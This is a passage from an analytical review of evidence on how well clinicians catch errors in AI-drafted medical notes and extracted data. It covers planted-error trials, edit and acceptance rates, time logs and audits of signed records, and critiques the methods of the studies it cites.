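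The effect persisted despite the course, but because both groups had taken it, the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect. The effect on those who read the suggestions may have been larger than the comparison indicates, because not everybody consulted ChatGPT.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of warnings, in which 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. The group shown these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

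A warning attached to a particular case thus seems to help more than general advice to be careful, which Lyell's students had also received. But the physicians saw both kinds of information at once, so it's unclear which one helped. The confidence interval runs from a trivial benefit to a large one. The study scored diagnostic reasoning, so its result can't be converted into the share of wrong recommendations that physicians rejected. The warnings also depend on the accuracy of the models that generate them. If those models also overlook the word "excluded", the reviewer sees a green light beside "diabetes".

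### Pre-filled labels on clinical text

Researchers who build datasets from medical documents face a similar confirmation problem, in a task closer to checking discrete fields. To save time, they have software label the text first (marking each drug or diagnosis, for example) and people correct the labels. They worry that this process, called pre-annotation, biases the annotators. The annotators normally have the source text in front of them, as a reviewer should.

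For *Digital Registrar*, a system that turns cancer pathology reports into structured data, two pathologists corrected a language model's draft for each report. Their agreement across 41 fields with fixed options was high (kappa 0.844). To test whether the draft had pulled them toward the same answers, they labeled 196 of the cases again without it. Their agreement hardly changed, and 72 of 93 comparisons by annotator, organ and field showed no difference.

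In contrast, agreement among Chen's oncologists rose sharply once they shared a draft. A pathology report usually gives one correct answer for tumor size or type, which reviewers can check in the text, while doctors can answer a worried patient in many acceptable ways. The comparison supports some optimism about extracting data from documents, but two people can agree on the same wrong value. The pathologists had also labeled these cases before with the draft's help, and may have remembered some of their answers.

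Other projects had mixed results. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, annotators marked names and other identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports. Pre-annotation made the work faster with little difference in quality, but the researchers warn that a different tool might have made the quality worse. In *SemClinBr*, a collection of Brazilian clinical notes, the annotation assistant saved time but helped spread inconsistencies. Such assistants base their suggestions partly on terms that people have already labeled, so they can suggest one annotator's mistake to the next. A tool that reads earlier notes in a patient's record could repeat errors in the same way.

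In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, the expert annotator was slightly less likely than the non-experts to add interactions that the software had missed. The researchers suspect that the expert relied on outside knowledge or read the rules too strictly. They call the comparison exploratory, and it included only one expert, so it is only weak evidence that a specialist may not always be the best person to check a well-defined list. Participants also complained about having to delete wrong suggestions, and some proposed that people label each section before seeing the software's suggestions, much as the Yale students did with their notes.

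Having a second program check the data does not guarantee a better result. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers inserted errors into data that people had extracted from ten documents for a literature review, then had a language model check the data against the documents. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four pieces of random text. It missed every entry that the researchers had moved to the wrong column or the wrong document. For many of the wrong entries, it cited a page number as the source, which would probably make a reviewer trust the entry more. The experiment tested one model in one configuration, so a newer model or one with better instructions might do much better.

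### How the test itself affects the catch rate

The proportion of wrong output in these experiments is higher than reviewers are likely to meet for serious errors in practice.

| Test | Wrong AI output | Right despite wrong output | Right without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro, patient messages | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) | 25% to 35% | No comparison |
| Dratsch, mammograms | 12 of 40 ratings (30%) | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) | No comparison |
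| Lyell and colleagues, prescriptions | 3 of 6 cases with alerts (50%) | 22% | 51% |

In the California pilot that Bala described, about one AI note in 19 had a serious error. At that rate, each of Biro's physicians would have seen roughly one faulty draft among the 18, and each would have had to review 76 to see four. Researchers raise the error rate to get enough data from busy people, and some say so. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes sets of reports with 127 planted errors, deliberately more concentrated than the 117 errors the researchers found in 800 ordinary reports. They call the results a stress test of detection and caution against reading them as real-world error rates.

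Tests with a high error rate probably overstate how well reviewers perform in practice, because someone who finds a mistake in one draft has good reason to read the next more carefully. If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, as radiologists did with cancers in Evans's mammogram study, physicians who caught a third of the errors in a test would catch a smaller share in their normal work. Medical Economics quotes Biro's team as saying that the large majority of sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant even during the test.

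But frequent errors can also lower the catch rate. When a draft contains several mistakes, a reviewer may correct the most obvious one and move on, thinking the check is done. Correcting mistakes also leaves less time for the remaining drafts. These effects matter most for long notes, which can contain several errors, and least for single coded entries.

Knowing that they are being tested can also lead participants to catch more errors or fewer. People tend to take more care when they know researchers will examine their work, and participants who suspect planted errors may look for them. Lyell's team reduced that risk by presenting the task as a trial of new prescribing software. But no real patient suffers if a participant misses something, and some will hurry to finish. Participants also don't know the patients, whereas a family doctor often would.

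The kind of errors researchers choose may matter as much as the number. Lyell's team had experts confirm that each dangerous drug was unambiguously wrong for the patient, which makes a miss easy to score but excludes the doubtful cases that are common in ordinary records. Almost any reviewer would catch most errors like "456 Care Road", but the same people would catch far fewer errors like a paracetamol dose at half the prescribed maximum, unless they could go back to the recording.

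## What acceptance rates, edits and review times show

Hospitals rarely plant errors in drafts to test their staff. They usually have data that clinicians generate as they work, such as which suggestions they accepted, which words they changed and how long they had a note open. Record systems and scribe vendors can collect this automatically for thousands of notes, much more cheaply than running an experiment with planted errors. But the data describe what the reviewer did, and good and bad checking can produce the same activity.

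| Measure | Definition | What a high value can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions that reviewers accept | Accurate software, or reviewers who accept everything |
| Edit rate | Share of a suggestion's words or fields that the reviewer changed | Many corrected errors, or a reviewer with firm views on style |
| Time on screen | Time during which the system counts the reviewer as having the suggestion open or working on it | Careful reading, or a telephone call |
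| Time from draft to signature | Time between the finished draft and its confirmation | A long check, or a draft that nobody opened until the next day |

Products define acceptance differently. One system may count an edited suggestion as accepted while another may not, so two hospitals can't compare their acceptance rates until they know which definition each system uses.

### Four reviews of an invented note

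Suppose the woman from the hospital letter sees her doctor about her blood pressure, and an AI scribe drafts a 200-word note. The table shows four ways the review could go. The draft is correct in the first, but in the other three it gives her ramipril dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

| Draft | What the doctor does | Edit rate | Time on screen | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reads every line and changes nothing | 0% | 1 minute | Correct |
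| Wrong dose | Takes a telephone call with the note open, then signs without reading | 0% | 1 minute | Wrong dose |
| Wrong dose | Rewrites 60 words of the history in her own style | 30% | 4 minutes | Wrong dose |
| Wrong dose | Changes "50" to "5" | 0.5% | 1 minute | Correct |

The first two reviews look identical in the log, although only one of the doctors read the note. The third doctor appears the most thorough but signed a tenfold overdose. A hospital that singled out notes with few edits would question the fourth doctor, even though that doctor fixed the only error in the draft.

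Real errors are often this small. A reviewer could have corrected "diabetes" in the letter, or the missing "null" in the demyelination result, by changing one or two words. In a long note, such a correction hardly affects the edit rate.

### Errors and edits in the Davis pilot

Taylor and colleagues collected error ratings and edit rates in the University of California, Davis pilot that Bala described. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days. Most rated fewer, and together they rated 356 notes, or 4.7% of the total. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form and typically did so about four hours after the visit.

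The physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Kind of error | Notes affected | Notes where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said in the visit but recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error that scored 4 or 5. Fabrications were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious (22% versus 11%), although these percentages are based on only 16 serious errors. One error with the top score was the omission of a CT scan the clinician had discussed. Another was an incorrect statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

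These figures count only the errors that physicians noticed in draft notes from their own visits. If a draft left out a detail that the physician had also forgotten, the omission would not be counted, so the true rate could be higher. But the form asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, so some of the omissions may reflect personal preference. Physicians had concerns about roughly a third of the notes, whereas residents in Biro's study found errors in 70%.

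The edit data came from the vendor, which could supply figures for only 960 individual notes because of technical problems. The median edit rate was 9.0% of words, and half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Differences in accuracy don't seem to explain that range. The ear, nose and throat specialists had the highest median edit rate of any specialty, at 34.4%, yet they gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. Family physicians changed a median of 8.3% of words, and some of their drafts scored as low as 1.8 out of 4. The ear, nose and throat results show that doctors can rewrite a third of a draft in which they see nothing wrong, but they are weak evidence about the specialty because they come from only three specialists, with edit data for 21 notes.

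The same pattern probably holds across the pilot. Physicians had no concerns about the accuracy of 68% of the rated notes but left only 15% unedited. If both samples resemble the pilot as a whole, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes despite having no such concerns.

Taylor and colleagues did not match the error ratings to the edits, so nobody knows whether physicians corrected the 19 notes with serious errors. About eight of the 143 unedited notes would have contained a serious error if editing were unrelated to errors, and fewer, perhaps none, if physicians edited whenever they saw one. The Davis team has started to study how the vendor's figures relate to physicians' ratings.

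The vendor's formula is also easy to misread. It divides the number of words the reviewer inserted, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median draft had 168 words, and clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted none. A draft of that length with 50 words added would have an edit rate of 23% under this formula, even though the clinician kept every word the software wrote. Deletions can push the rate above 100%. For example, cutting 120 words from a 200-word draft leaves 80 words and gives an edit rate of 150%.

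### What clinicians change, and whether they change less over time

The content of edits is more informative than their number. Guo, Hu and colleagues examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). Forty percent of the passages involved changes to tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% to symptoms, 27.3% to medication and 25.9% to diagnoses. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were much less common. One clinician changed a twice-daily dose from "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Others weakened claims that the software had made too firmly, changing "due to" to "likely due to", for example.

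Most edits in this sample affected clinical content, but they weren't necessarily corrections. A clinician who changes "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail to a statement that may already have been true. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits and didn't verify either version, so they could not tell how many edits fixed an error or introduced one. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study provides no evidence about unedited notes.

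*Actionable Feedback* (2026), which covers AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from "personal" ones, which depend on individual taste. Replacing a vague admission diagnosis with the one that doctors later established would presumably be global. Cutting a detail that another doctor would have kept is personal. A count of global edits should track errors better than the total edit rate does, but it still leaves out any errors the reviewer failed to correct.

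Clinicians also differ greatly in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classifies 175 clinicians as moderate editors and 28 as high-intensity editors, who probably restructured whole drafts. A hospital's average edit rate could therefore rise or fall because different clinicians started using the scribe. Comparing each clinician's edit rate with their own earlier rate avoids that problem.

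An edit rate may fall because the drafts improved, because the clinician stopped making stylistic changes, or because the clinician stopped reading the drafts. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomized trial, reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians got AI support, and from 1.27 to 1.23 in the control group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper interprets the decline among AI users as a sign that the software did not add to the work of review or adversely affect documentation. The first conclusion is plausible but weakly supported, and the second doesn't follow, because less careful review would also produce fewer revisions.

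Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, to detect changes in vigilance early. This seems sensible as a warning. If a doctor's share of unedited notes jumps from 10% to 60%, someone should compare a few of those notes with their sources. The pilot by Taylor and colleagues lasted only two months, too short to show what long-term reviewing habits physicians develop.

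### The Dartmouth estimate of editing work

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied replies to patients' messages. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff at a large rural health system and used 144,000 of them to train models. The evaluation sets contained 700 messages in total. They estimated how much editing each AI draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and no clinician edited a draft for the study.

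A language model trained for the task matched sentences in the clinician's reply to sentences in the draft. Unmatched sentences in the reply counted as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched text in the draft counted as text to delete. For example, if the reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match, recall (the share of the reply that the draft already covers) is 2/4 and precision (the share of the draft worth keeping) is 2/8. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.33 in this example. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret it as the proportion of editing that the draft saves.

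The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, meaning their drafts saved about a quarter of the editing. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored about the same, 0.24. Competent clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, and most of the estimated edits probably reflect those differences rather than errors.

The Dartmouth method assumes that a clinician would edit the draft into the reply they would have written anyway. Chen's radiation oncologists instead stayed close to the drafts, even though the replies they wrote on their own were much shorter. Real reviewers would therefore probably make far fewer edits than the method predicts, including fewer of the edits that matter. In an example from the university's press release, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI reply suggested she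 might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who saw the draft first might not have thought to ask about pregnancy.

Dartmouth's release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, overstates the evidence. It says physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them, but leaves measuring editing time to future work. It also describes the study as being about a portal that uses AI to draft replies, although according to the paper, the hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models for live messages.

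### Why time logs don't reveal how long review took

Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save time, so researchers have measured time more thoroughly than accuracy. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), or about 10% less. Their total time in the electronic health record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%.

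Those 16 minutes are the time saved on writing minus the time added by reading drafts. If a doctor used to write a note in ten minutes and now finishes it in eight, she saves two minutes whether she checks the draft for seven minutes or for only one and spends the rest typing the treatment plan. The average also includes many notes that clinicians wrote without the scribe, because the study counted anyone with access as an adopter and only about a third used it for at least half of their visits. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking documentation for accuracy, among other tasks, but they did not measure how clinicians used it.

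Activity logs often combine the time spent reading, editing and writing notes. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) used Epic's log to study 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, and found that this combined time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. In a survey, 86.5% of the physicians thought the AI scribe saved them time, but their impressions were not associated overall with the savings in the log. If doctors can't judge how much time a scribe saves them, they may also misjudge how long they spend checking its notes.

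The San Francisco study also predicts that editing time should fall as the software improves and physicians come to trust it more. That would be a real benefit if the drafts were better, but editing time would also fall if physicians simply trusted the software more and checked its drafts less carefully, as Preston and colleagues expect.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring review on its own, because it separated the time spent revising a note from the time spent first composing it. The study covered 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without an AI scribe, median editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without, and the typical difference for the same clinician was about ten seconds. Clinicians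 typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, so some may have replaced typing with reading.

The researchers' measure of editing time can miss both careful reading and signing without review. Timing started with the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft was ready, and it stopped when the keyboard and mouse had been idle for more than 60 seconds. Time a doctor spent carefully reading a long note without touching either might therefore not be counted. The researchers also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, treating them as implausible data. That is reasonable in a study of workload, but for a study of review it removes the notes that somebody may have signed without looking.

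Time from draft to signature measures how soon clinicians finish a note. Inova's clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones, and in the Chicago pilot Pearlman and colleagues found a reduction of 7.1 hours. Clinicians who sign earlier should remember the visit better. But a clinician who signs ten hours after a visit may have read the note for ten minutes or ten seconds, so the time to signature doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed it.

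A hospital can learn more from very short times on screen than from long ones. The emergency department evaluation estimated from reading speed that reading every one of the 44,589 words in its 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per draft. Checking a draft takes longer than reading it. *For the record*, a review of scribe research, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, though those drafts may have been longer. A doctor who signs a 168-word draft five seconds after opening it in the record system almost certainly hasn't read it all, but the hospital would have to make sure that she hadn't already read it in the vendor's phone app, where the record system may not time her reading.

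### Acceptance of suggested diagnoses and orders

For discrete fields, the obvious measure is the share of suggestions that reviewers accept. Suppose again that the software finds six items in the hospital letter and only "diabetes" is wrong. A reviewer who rejects "diabetes" accepts five of six, or 83%. A reviewer who rejects ramipril and accepts "diabetes" also accepts 83%, but leaves two errors in the record.

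Acceptance rates become less useful for detecting careless review as the software gets better. If 196 of 200 suggestions are right, a perfect reviewer accepts 98% and someone who accepts everything without reading reaches 100%. Ordinary disagreements, such as whether a minor, long-healed injury belongs on a problem list, can easily hide a difference of two percentage points. Information the software fails to extract doesn't affect the rate, because there is no suggestion to accept or reject.

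Wright and colleagues published a randomized trial of suggested problem-list entries in 2012, long before current AI scribes. A trial can show whether suggestions lead clinicians to add more diagnoses, but acceptance alone can't establish that those diagnoses are correct. Somebody has to check them against the evidence in each patient's record.

Counts of whole notes can be similarly misleading as acceptance rates. Inova's clinicians started 17,780 recordings, and 13,400 of them (75%) led to a signed AI note. Kashiouris and colleagues describe the remaining recordings as having no generated note, so they don't show that clinicians read and rejected a quarter of the drafts.

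### Corrections that nobody counts

When a doctor changes 50 mg to 5 mg before signing, the patient's record is correct and there is usually nothing to report. The hospital may keep only the signed version. If the vendor keeps the draft, comparing the two shows that a number changed but not why. The doctor might have corrected the software's mistake or decided during the review to lower the dose.

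The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* describes an argument at a conference in Birmingham, England. A panel presenting a 15-month pilot of the AI scribe Heidi, which covered 55 practices and more than 30,000 consultations, mentioned that the scribe made mistakes about one time in ten. Someone objected that when a doctor corrects an invented dose, the harm is prevented but the failure still happened, and asked why the regulator didn't want to hear about it. The account comes from an unnamed attendee and doesn't define an error, so the 10% is only a rough indication. The article also goes from a 10% error rate to the idea that clinicians spot nine in ten hallucinations, but the error rate measures how often the software makes mistakes, not how often clinicians catch them.

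A hospital can't calculate a catch rate, the share of the software's errors that reviewers fix, without counting their corrections. If the software makes 100 errors at one practice and reviewers fix 90, while at another it makes 20 and they fix 10, both practices end up with 10 errors in signed records. Counting only those errors makes the two look the same. The first practice has attentive reviewers but bad software, so more errors will get through as soon as the reviewers get busy. The second has better software, but its reviewers miss half of the errors.

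The Medical Republic proposes a button that lets the doctor mark an error with one tap while editing. This would separate corrections from changes of style, and the reports could show a vendor which drugs its product repeatedly confuses. But the button would still count only errors that someone noticed, and busy doctors would have to remember to press it. The Davis physicians had volunteered to rate 20 drafts each, received regular reminders and needed well under a minute for a typical form, yet they rated a median of only 11.

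## What audits of signed records show

A signed record still contains the errors its reviewer missed but shows no trace of those the reviewer corrected. An auditor can compare a signed note with the recording or letter it came from and list the errors that remain. If the auditor also has the software's original draft, counting the errors in both versions shows how many the reviewer removed.

### Dictated notes before and after signature

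One detailed audit, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), predates AI scribes. It followed 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health care organizations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

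The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying the audio at different speeds. They then counted the words wrongly added, dropped or changed in each version of the note. Two practicing physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | All errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a significant error |
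|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The researchers' transcripts contained 110,180 words in total, which confirms the three rates. The paper gives both 239 and 128 as the number of errors in office notes after the transcriptionist's check, but only 128 fits the total of 461.

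Transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the significant ones. Physicians then removed 29% of the remaining errors and 49% of the remaining significant ones. These are net figures, so a physician who fixed three errors and introduced one would count as having removed two.

The physicians' results varied by type of note and by content. They removed 59% of the remaining errors from office notes, but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from operative notes. Errors about medication fell from 15 to 6 at signature, while errors about diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18 and errors about physical examinations stayed at 15. These counts are small, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the differences.

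One of the surviving errors closely resembles the missing "excluded" in the hospital letter. A physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the signed note described a regular dose rather than one to take only when in pain.

Other errors were obvious to anyone who read the note. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Some physicians evidently either signed without reading the whole note or saw the blank and left it. Physicians did edit many notes, adding information to 59 and deleting some from 37. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature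 after transcription, and one waited 146 days, during which other staff could already view it.

### A dedicated checker and a signer

Transcriptionists and physicians reviewed different texts, so the audit's figures of 94% and 29% can't show that a dedicated checker is about three times as good as a physician who signs. Transcriptionists received text with an error about every 14 words, and many of the errors were obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy". Physicians received text with an error about every 240 words, after the transcriptionists had removed the easy ones. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as radiologists did with cancers in the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues.

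The method may also slightly favor the transcriptionists. The students who prepared the reference transcripts used the transcriptionists' versions as a guide while they listened, so they may have repeated some of the transcriptionists' mistakes. In a sample of 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found.

A fair comparison would give the software's raw text to both groups. The audit does show that trained checkers who have the recording can remove about nine in ten errors from poor text. It also shows that about half of the remaining significant errors were still there after a physician signed the record.

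Zhou's figures also appear in the discussion of AI scribes. *For the record*, the review of scribe research, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% as support for the claim that human review makes a meaningful difference. Those numbers match the share of Zhou's notes that had at least one such error. But most of the fall, from 63.6% to 14.7%, happened before the physicians saw the text. Normally no transcriptionist corrects an AI scribe's text first, so the full fall greatly overstates the evidence for review by a clinician alone. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors could increase if hospitals shifted all the editing to clinicians who can't review their notes adequately.

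The audit also covers older technology. Speech recognition in 2016 often produced garbled words, which are easy to see, while an AI scribe writes fluent sentences and selects what to include. Zhou's team compared each note with the dictation, not with the visit, so if a physician examined the left knee but dictated "right", a note with "right" counted as correct.

### Errors in notes written without AI

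Comparing signed notes with the actual visits reveals far more errors, even when no AI was involved. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent actors posing as patients to 36 physicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. The actors secretly recorded the visits, and the researchers compared the recordings with the physicians' notes.

The 105 notes contained 636 errors, or about six each, and 90% of notes had at least one. Physicians left out a finding from the visit in 455 cases and recorded one that never occurred in the other 181, which would count as a fabrication in an AI draft. Weiner and colleagues caution against generalizing from a small group of physicians in a single health system, but conclude that nobody should assume a medical record reflects the care a patient received.

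An audio recording can miss a silent examination, so Berdahl, Moran and colleagues put trained observers in the room for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019). The observers followed nine resident doctors through 180 visits in two emergency departments. The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how they spent their time. Three other residents withdrew after learning its real purpose, citing privacy.

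In the review of systems section of the note, a doctor records which body systems they asked about, such as the heart or the digestive system. Recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the systems listed. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems for which the note described something they could have seen, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. The resident and a senior doctor had both signed each note.

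Much of the gap in the review of systems came from a single sentence. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or something similar, which the researchers took to mean all 14 had been covered. The recordings of those visits typically supported five. When the researchers ignored that sentence and counted only the systems doctors had listed individually, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Years before AI scribes, doctors were already using one sentence to vouch for many checks at once, including checks they had not made.

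Most of the unsupported entries described parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, notes described an unsupported examination of the abdomen or genitals in 3 of 55 cases (5%), but of the ears, nose or throat in 27 of 33 (82%). Doctors seem to have been careful with the findings they needed and let standard text fill in the rest. Anyone who later relies on that text, for example to date the first sign of a throat tumor, could be badly misled.

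Human scribes made little difference to accuracy. With a scribe, observation confirmed 36.7% of the review of systems and 53.6% of the examination, compared with 40.1% and 52.8% without one. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, and scribes worked at only one of the two sites, but the results do not suggest that scribes fixed the problem.

A later study of real visits in the Veterans Affairs system, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared notes with transcripts of 49 visits to 11 clinicians and found less dramatic but still common problems. Thirty-one notes accurately reflected the issues the patient had raised, and 21 accurately reflected those the clinician had raised. Most notes left out some aspect of the visit.

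These results are a necessary baseline, but they can't be compared with the error rates for AI drafts because the studies counted different things. Weiner's team counted individual findings, Berdahl's counted body systems, and the August 2026 census of AI scribes counted only errors that survived a hostile review. A signed AI-assisted note with several errors may be no worse than what the same doctor used to type. If the drafts are better than the old notes, records could improve after a hospital buys a scribe even when confirmation catches almost no errors.

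### The comparison by Palm and colleagues

The vendor study by Palm and colleagues applied the same standard to AI notes and physicians' notes of the same visits. Its figure for fabrications was 31% in the AI notes and 20% in the physicians' notes, but the 20% is not a baseline for signed records.

The physicians who wrote the comparison notes had never met the patients and worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the software. One physician wrote all the notes for each of the five specialties, so the 20% figure depends heavily on the habits of five people. The AI notes were unedited drafts from October 2024. Neither set went through the usual process, in which a clinician sees the patient and then signs the note.

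Raters flagged hallucinations in one in five notes that physicians wrote from transcripts, probably because they answered a yes-or-no question about whether a note contained a hallucination and counted some reasonable inferences. A doctor who hears about a runny nose and a cough may write "viral infection" although nobody said so. Fox and colleagues remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physician-written notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product. They also cite a 2026 study by a vendor's research team, Vachhani and colleagues, in which treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of flagged content almost fourfold.

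The difference of 11 percentage points is more informative than either figure alone, because the raters did not know which notes were AI-written and judged both kinds by the same rule. It suggests that this product's drafts contained more unsupported content than notes by physicians working from the same material. The raters nevertheless preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, so clinicians' satisfaction with a scribe may not mean that its notes contain less fabrication.

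### What studies have compared in AI-assisted notes

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compared AI-assisted notes or discrete fields, taken from a working record system after signature, with the recording, letter or older record they came from. Such a study may exist, but the literature that Fox and colleagues survey has the same gap. The scribe audits they discuss mostly test drafts, often from simulated visits. They also cite a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025), which covered 48,349 visits with two AI scribes. The signed notes from those visits could have been audited, but the trial's data on errors came from a survey of physicians.

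The studies that come closest each lack a piece:

| Study | Version after review | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | None, drafts only | Drafts compared with the full transcript |
| Taylor and colleagues | None, drafts only | Drafts compared with what the physician knew of the visit |
| Guo and colleagues | Clinicians' final notes | The AI draft |
| Song and colleagues | Edited notes in a test system | The AI draft and notes written without AI |
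| Zhou and colleagues | Signed notes, without generative AI | A recording of the dictation |

Like the study by Guo and colleagues, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes, which doesn't show which version is right. It found that when clinicians replaced passages in the drafts, they added hedging (words such as "possible" or "likely") more often than they removed it. The pattern differed by vendor and by specialty. If a doctor said "possible angina" and the draft said "angina", adding "possible" corrects a potentially serious error. If the doctor had been certain, the same edit makes the record less accurate. An auditor would need the recording to tell which happened.

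*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to an audit of AI-assisted notes after review. Six emergency physicians at a large hospital in Seoul each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a copy of the record system. After an hour's break, they went through the same cases in a different order, editing drafts written by a language model. The model had no recorded conversation and used the initial emergency record and either the specialist consultation request or the list of prescriptions, so the task was more like extracting data from a hospital letter than transcribing a visit.

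The researchers found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had done neither. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. This is a much better result than in Biro's test with patient messages, but it comes from one error, in a case that every physician had written up earlier the same day, and very few clinicians who confirm a draft have just written their own version.

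The drafts also had six omissions. In 21 of 36 cases (58%), physicians had also left the missing items out of the notes they wrote without AI. Song and colleagues reasonably infer that most of the omitted details were unimportant. The software may instead tend to leave out the same things people do, which would make the omissions hard for reviewers to notice. The audit did not report whether physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, so we don't know what share of the omissions they caught.

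Three senior physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each was written. The edited notes scored better than the ones written without AI. However, the unedited AI drafts scored slightly higher than the edited versions for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38), so the edits may have made the drafts slightly worse overall.

There are good reasons to doubt the differences in completeness and correctness between the drafts and the edited notes. The raters saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognize it. When only each rater's first viewing of a case was counted, the differences were not statistically significant. The raters also agreed poorly about what was correct (an intraclass correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the lost completeness probably came from deliberate cuts,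 since the edited notes were more concise than the drafts.

Still, the physicians stayed close to the software's text, as the radiation oncologists did in Chen's study of patient messages. On a 0-to-1 scale of overlap in wording, the physicians' edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the notes they had written themselves about the same patients. One of the six physicians was an exception.

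The missing audit is feasible. To check human-written notes, researchers have made their own recordings. *Lost in transcription*, for example, compared film of the discussions on 135 surgical ward rounds with the patients' case notes. An AI scribe makes a recording anyway, but many organizations delete it soon after the clinician signs the note, and hospitals often keep only the signed version.

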